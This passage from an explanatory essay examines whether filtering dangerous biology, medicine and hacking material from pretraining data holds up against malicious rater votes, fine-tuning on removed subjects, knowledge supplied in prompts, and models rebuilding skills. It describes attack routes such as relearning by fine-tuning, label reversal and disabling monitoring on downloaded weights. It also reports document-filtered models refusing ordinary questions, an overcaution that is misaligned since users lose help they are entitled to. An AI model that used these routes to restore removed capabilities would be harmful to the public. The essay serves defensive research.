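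Their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters. When trained on token-filtered data, it predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Models trained on filtered data scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and one model described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

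Small amounts of content that a filter misses matter because models can learn from them. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2 picked up basic French from phrases scattered through English documents. Their best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on about 11% of tokens. When they added random errors to its labels, even a small increase made filtering much less effective. Lowering the threshold for removal can make up for a poor classifier, but the model also loses some of its other abilities.

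Dangerous material that survives filtering matters even more when people vote on the model's answers, because votes can amplify any answer that appears occasionally. Suppose a filter lowers the probability of a dangerous answer from one in 1,000 to one in a billion. Raters who choose among four answers would then need at least ten more rounds to make it common than they would without the filter.

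### Content the model can rebuild

A model may not need examples of a skill if it has learned most of what the skill requires. In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model that anyone can download. During development, the company noticed that the model was getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot traced this to security material in the model's general training data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning. For the public release, it removed both but kept the ordinary programming tasks.

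Moonshot then compared versions trained with and without the security material. Each had up to three attempts at exploiting recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The version trained on everything solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%. Training without the security material therefore still produced 47.7 of the 57.2 points of improvement, or about five sixths. Exploiting a flaw means reading code, finding a mistake and writing a program that uses it, and ordinary programming tasks teach much of that.

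However, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as a version of K3 with further training, so Moonshot filtered only the later training and the model kept whatever K3 had learned about hacking. The comparison is good evidence that removing a topic from later training does little when the model already has the basics and closely related tasks remain, but it is weaker evidence about a model that never had the basics.

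Filtering also seems to work poorly against rude or hateful text. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two 2025 studies, one by Maini and colleagues and one by Li and colleagues, in which the researchers filtered out toxic and other harmful material and then gave the models safety training. Some filtered models were easier to trick into bad behavior than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues also attacked the models from Maini's study and found that filtering did not consistently make them harder to corrupt.

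A handful of studies suggest that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small number of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness, which require no special knowledge. A model that has learned ordinary English can compose an insult from words that no filter would remove. This is still a hypothesis, but the Moonshot result is consistent with it if hacking is largely a general programming skill.

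To keep a model from producing a combination, a developer has to remove one of its parts from the training data. To stop an image model from drawing the woodcut giraffes from the earlier example, the developer would have to delete every image of a giraffe or every woodcut, including the harmless ones. Child-safety organizations apply this principle when they ask developers of image generators to keep depictions of children separate from adult material in training data.

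Filtering training data to separate two concepts is impractical when both are useful. An image generator trained without woodcuts loses only one style, but removing programming from a coding model's data would make the model useless. Dangerous biology falls between these cases. Many of the laboratory techniques involved are also used in ordinary medicine, but some details appear only in specialist papers that a developer could leave out.

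### What later training can put back

Training on unrelated text does not appear to undo the effects of filtering. When O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models further on Wikipedia articles, the models' scores on dangerous biology did not improve.

O'Brien and colleagues then trained the models on the removed subject, using up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of text about dual-use biology. By their estimate, the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added after pretraining.

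This is encouraging for a company that trains on votes. A vote carries at most a bit or two of information, far less than a page of biology. If training on 305 million tokens of relevant text does not easily restore the knowledge, votes from people who don't know the subject are unlikely to. The comparison is rough, though, because malicious raters can concentrate on one answer, while a collection of documents covers a whole field.

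The filter slows relearning but doesn't prevent it. The attack used 305 million tokens, less than 0.06% of the 550 billion that O'Brien and colleagues had trained each model on, and took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. They expect an attacker's main difficulty to be finding good text. The biology documents came from a set of data and tests that cost over $200,000 to make.

Rathi and Radford measured how much medical text a filtered model needed to match an unfiltered one. They compared this with unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge a model has already learned. For their largest models, undoing token filtering took 13 times as much text as undoing unlearning. Undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as much, a much smaller advantage over unlearning than O'Brien and colleagues found. The two teams used different unlearning methods and different measures of recovery,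 so it is hard to say which figure would apply to a commercial model.

*Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI tested what a well-equipped attacker could do with its open-weight model gpt-oss. The company trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, with access to a web browser for the biology tasks. The resulting model still did worse than OpenAI's o3, a leading closed model at the time. OpenAI concluded that the trained model had not reached the company's "High" risk level in either field, and that existing open models nearly matched it on most of the biology tests. The study compared finished models with one another, so it helps estimate the danger of releasing gpt-oss but gives little evidence about filtering.

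An easier way to give a model the missing knowledge is to put it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts a model's internal activity when it processes harmful text, made it much harder to get answers this way. But no tested combination of safeguards withstood an attack that both trained the model on biology and gave it the abstract.

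Ordinary use of a chat product could bring filtered material back into training without any attacker. Suppose the filtered model has a search tool. A student asks about a virus, the tool fetches a paper, the model summarizes it, and the student clicks thumbs-up. If the company trains on that summary, the model may later write some of the removed biology without the paper. Malicious raters could cause this on purpose, much as the simulated attackers in *LLM Hypnosis* taught a model about an invented animal.

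O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone with a search tool could have found the paper without the model, so the first answer adds little danger. Training on many such answers could do more harm, because the knowledge would then be in the weights, where every user could reach it.

### What raters can recognize

Voting on a model's answers works best when raters can tell which answer is closer to the goal and the model sometimes produces answers that are closer. Filtering the training data affects only the second condition, and only if the model can't rebuild the content from the remaining data. This suggests that filtering should hold best when the model can't rebuild the content and raters can't tell which answers are closer to it.

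| Content removed | Can ordinary raters recognize progress? | Can the model build it from what remains? | Expected strength of filtering against votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpublished laboratory measurement | No | No | Very strong |
| Details of a specialist laboratory method | Rarely | Partly, if the model is strong | Strong |
| Giraffe, for an image generator trained only on faces | Yes | Probably not | Fairly strong |
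| Working attack on a program | Yes, by running it | Largely, from programming skill | Weak |
| Woodcut giraffe | Yes | Yes, if both parts remain | Weak |
| Insults | Yes | Yes, from ordinary words | Weak |

The last column is a prediction from experiments that each tested only part of the problem. The giraffe in the third row is the least certain case. The StyleGAN experiments suggest that raters would have no series of gradually more giraffe-like faces to follow, but those generators are old and their weights never changed. A generator might slowly learn to draw longer necks if a company retrained it on the strangest faces that people picked.

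For specialist biology, raters without expertise would mostly teach the model to sound expert, for example by inventing exact temperatures. That is a problem for anyone who relies on the answer, but it does not restore the knowledge that filtering removed.

Even a few experts could change this by working together, but it would be quicker for them to type the answer into a prompt than to vote. A company concerned about expert attackers should therefore focus on prompts first.

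### Whether a strong model can work it out again

All of the experiments that trained models from scratch on filtered data used small models by current standards. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, while Kimi K3 has nearly 3 trillion. A much stronger model might learn a removed subject from a few documents that the filter missed, or infer it from the science that the filter allowed.

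The evidence is mixed on whether filtering works better in larger models. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew as the models got larger. But larger models needed less medical text to undo the filtering, relative to the computing power used to pretrain them. Rathi and Radford warn that filtering could become less effective in models larger than any they tested, and call for experiments on models with more than 7 billion parameters.

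The evidence that reinforcement learning can teach models to combine known steps adds to the concern, as does the AI proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. But mathematics is especially suited to combining known steps, because a proof follows from known assumptions and a program can check every step.

Biology depends much more on measurement. How a particular virus behaves in a particular cell often can't be deduced from textbooks, so a model that reasons from them can only guess. Its guesses may still be valuable, because a short list of good candidates can save a laboratory a lot of work. Filtering should therefore give less protection against strong models when the removed content follows from general principles, and more when someone had to discover it by experiment.

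Filtering could still be useful when a company runs the model on its own servers. Rathi and Radford argue that a model that has to work out dangerous content will write a good deal of reasoning first, which gives monitoring software more to examine. This doesn't help once people have downloaded the weights, because they can turn the monitoring off.

If a model sometimes derives the right answer, raters who can tell it from the wrong ones can also select it. Few human raters could do this, but a stronger AI rater trained on unfiltered data might, and it could judge millions of answers.

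### What developers can do

A developer who filters pretraining data should apply the same filter to everything the model learns from afterward, including users' prompts, pages that search tools fetch, answers that contractors write, and answers that people voted on. The extra computation should be manageable, since O'Brien and colleagues' classifier used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

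When the filter flags an answer, the safest course is to drop the whole comparison. If a developer instead keeps it and marks the dangerous answer as rejected, the text stays in the dataset. The model could then learn to produce it because of a bug like the one in OpenAI's GPT-2 experiment or an attacker who reverses labels.

A model can learn to refuse dangerous questions without seeing dangerous answers. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The token-filtered model refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and refused ordinary questions no more often. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Filtering can therefore help or hinder refusal training, depending on whether the developer filters tokens or whole documents.

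Running the filter on the model's own answers also gives early warning. In the example that started at one in a billion, suppose the filter scans a million answers per round, catches all the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would raise about 10,000 false alarms per round, give or take about 100 by chance. The roughly 260 dangerous answers in round 9 would begin to show as an increase in flagged answers. The roughly 1,000 in round 10 would be hard to miss, and the developer would still have about four rounds before the content became common. This assumes a steady false-alarm rate, but the rate could shift as the model changes, so someone would have to read a sample of the flagged answers.

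The developer should also test for each removed category after every preference update. Multiple-choice questions alone are not enough, since a model can get better at the format without learning the subject. When O'Brien and colleagues trained models on deliberately false biology, the models' scores on dangerous biology often rose, probably because biological-sounding text helped them exploit shortcuts in the questions. Open-ended questions, graded by someone who knows the subject, would be harder to pass without that knowledge.

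Measuring how fast the model learns the removed subject could reveal changes that ordinary questions miss. After each update, the developer would train a copy of the model on the same documents about that subject and record how many steps it takes to reach a given score. If the number of steps falls sharply from one version to the next, the updates have probably weakened the filter's effect, even if the model still can't answer questions about the subject.

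Limiting drift from the reference model also helps, but the usual measure, KL divergence averaged over all prompts, can miss a large change on a few of them. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 concerns the removed biology. If the model goes from writing the biology in one in a billion answers to those prompts to writing it in half of them, the average can rise by less than 0.01 nats. A developer should therefore measure divergence separately on prompts about removed subjects. The reference model should also stay the same across updates, because replacing it with the latest version every month lets many small changes add up. A developer that retrains on outputs users picked can keep a high share of the filtered original data in every round, as the earlier calculations suggest.

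O'Brien and colleagues found that further training on Wikipedia articles quickly made circuit breaking, a safeguard added after the original training, ineffective, but did not change the effects of filtering. A company that relies on circuit breaking to stop a model from using dangerous text in its prompt may therefore lose that protection through benign updates, and would have to test and reapply it after each one.

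Some users need the removed knowledge for good reasons. Rathi and Radford suggest offering the filtered model to the public and a fully capable one to trusted users. O'Brien and colleagues propose a variation in which the filtered model can look up the removed material in a database, but only for trusted users. In both cases, the company should keep those users' conversations out of the public model's training data, or the knowledge could return through their votes.

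### The twin-model experiment

None of the filtering studies had raters vote on a filtered model's answers over repeated rounds, and the studies of malicious raters did not use a model with verified gaps in its knowledge. A direct test would have malicious raters vote over repeated rounds on answers from a filtered model whose gaps had been verified.

Researchers would take two models that differ only in whether their pretraining data was filtered. O'Brien and colleagues have released suitable 6.9-billion-parameter models. These models can't hold a conversation, so both would first need the same chat training on filtered examples. A harmless subject such as medicine would be better than dangerous biology, because a successful attack would then do no damage.

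Both models would go through the same rounds of preference training with several simulated rater pools. One pool would vote honestly on ordinary prompts. A second would favor answers that look medical, without knowing whether they are correct. A third would vote using an answer key, and a fourth would have the key and also write its own prompts containing medical facts. Each pool would cast the same number of votes, with separate runs for RLHF, DPO and retraining on the answers raters picked.

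The raters with the answer key should see only half of the test questions. If the filtered model improves only on that half, it has learned particular answers from the votes. If it also improves on the other half, then probably either the votes have revived medical knowledge that the filter failed to remove, or the model has worked out some medical knowledge itself. The unfiltered twin would show how quickly votes bring out knowledge that a model certainly has.

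If the argument for filtering is right, the second pool will make the filtered model sound more medical but no more accurate. A clear gain in accuracy would count against filtering, because it would mean that people who know nothing about a subject can use ratings to make a model more accurate on it. The fourth pool should be able to steer the model toward the missing content most easily, and the difference between its results and the third pool's would show how much protection a company gets from keeping users' prompts out of training.

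Repeating the experiment on insults, or on an image generator with one style removed, would test whether recognizable content comes back faster. The tests would also need to cover a range of model sizes, since a result at 6.9 billion parameters might not hold for a model hundreds of times larger.
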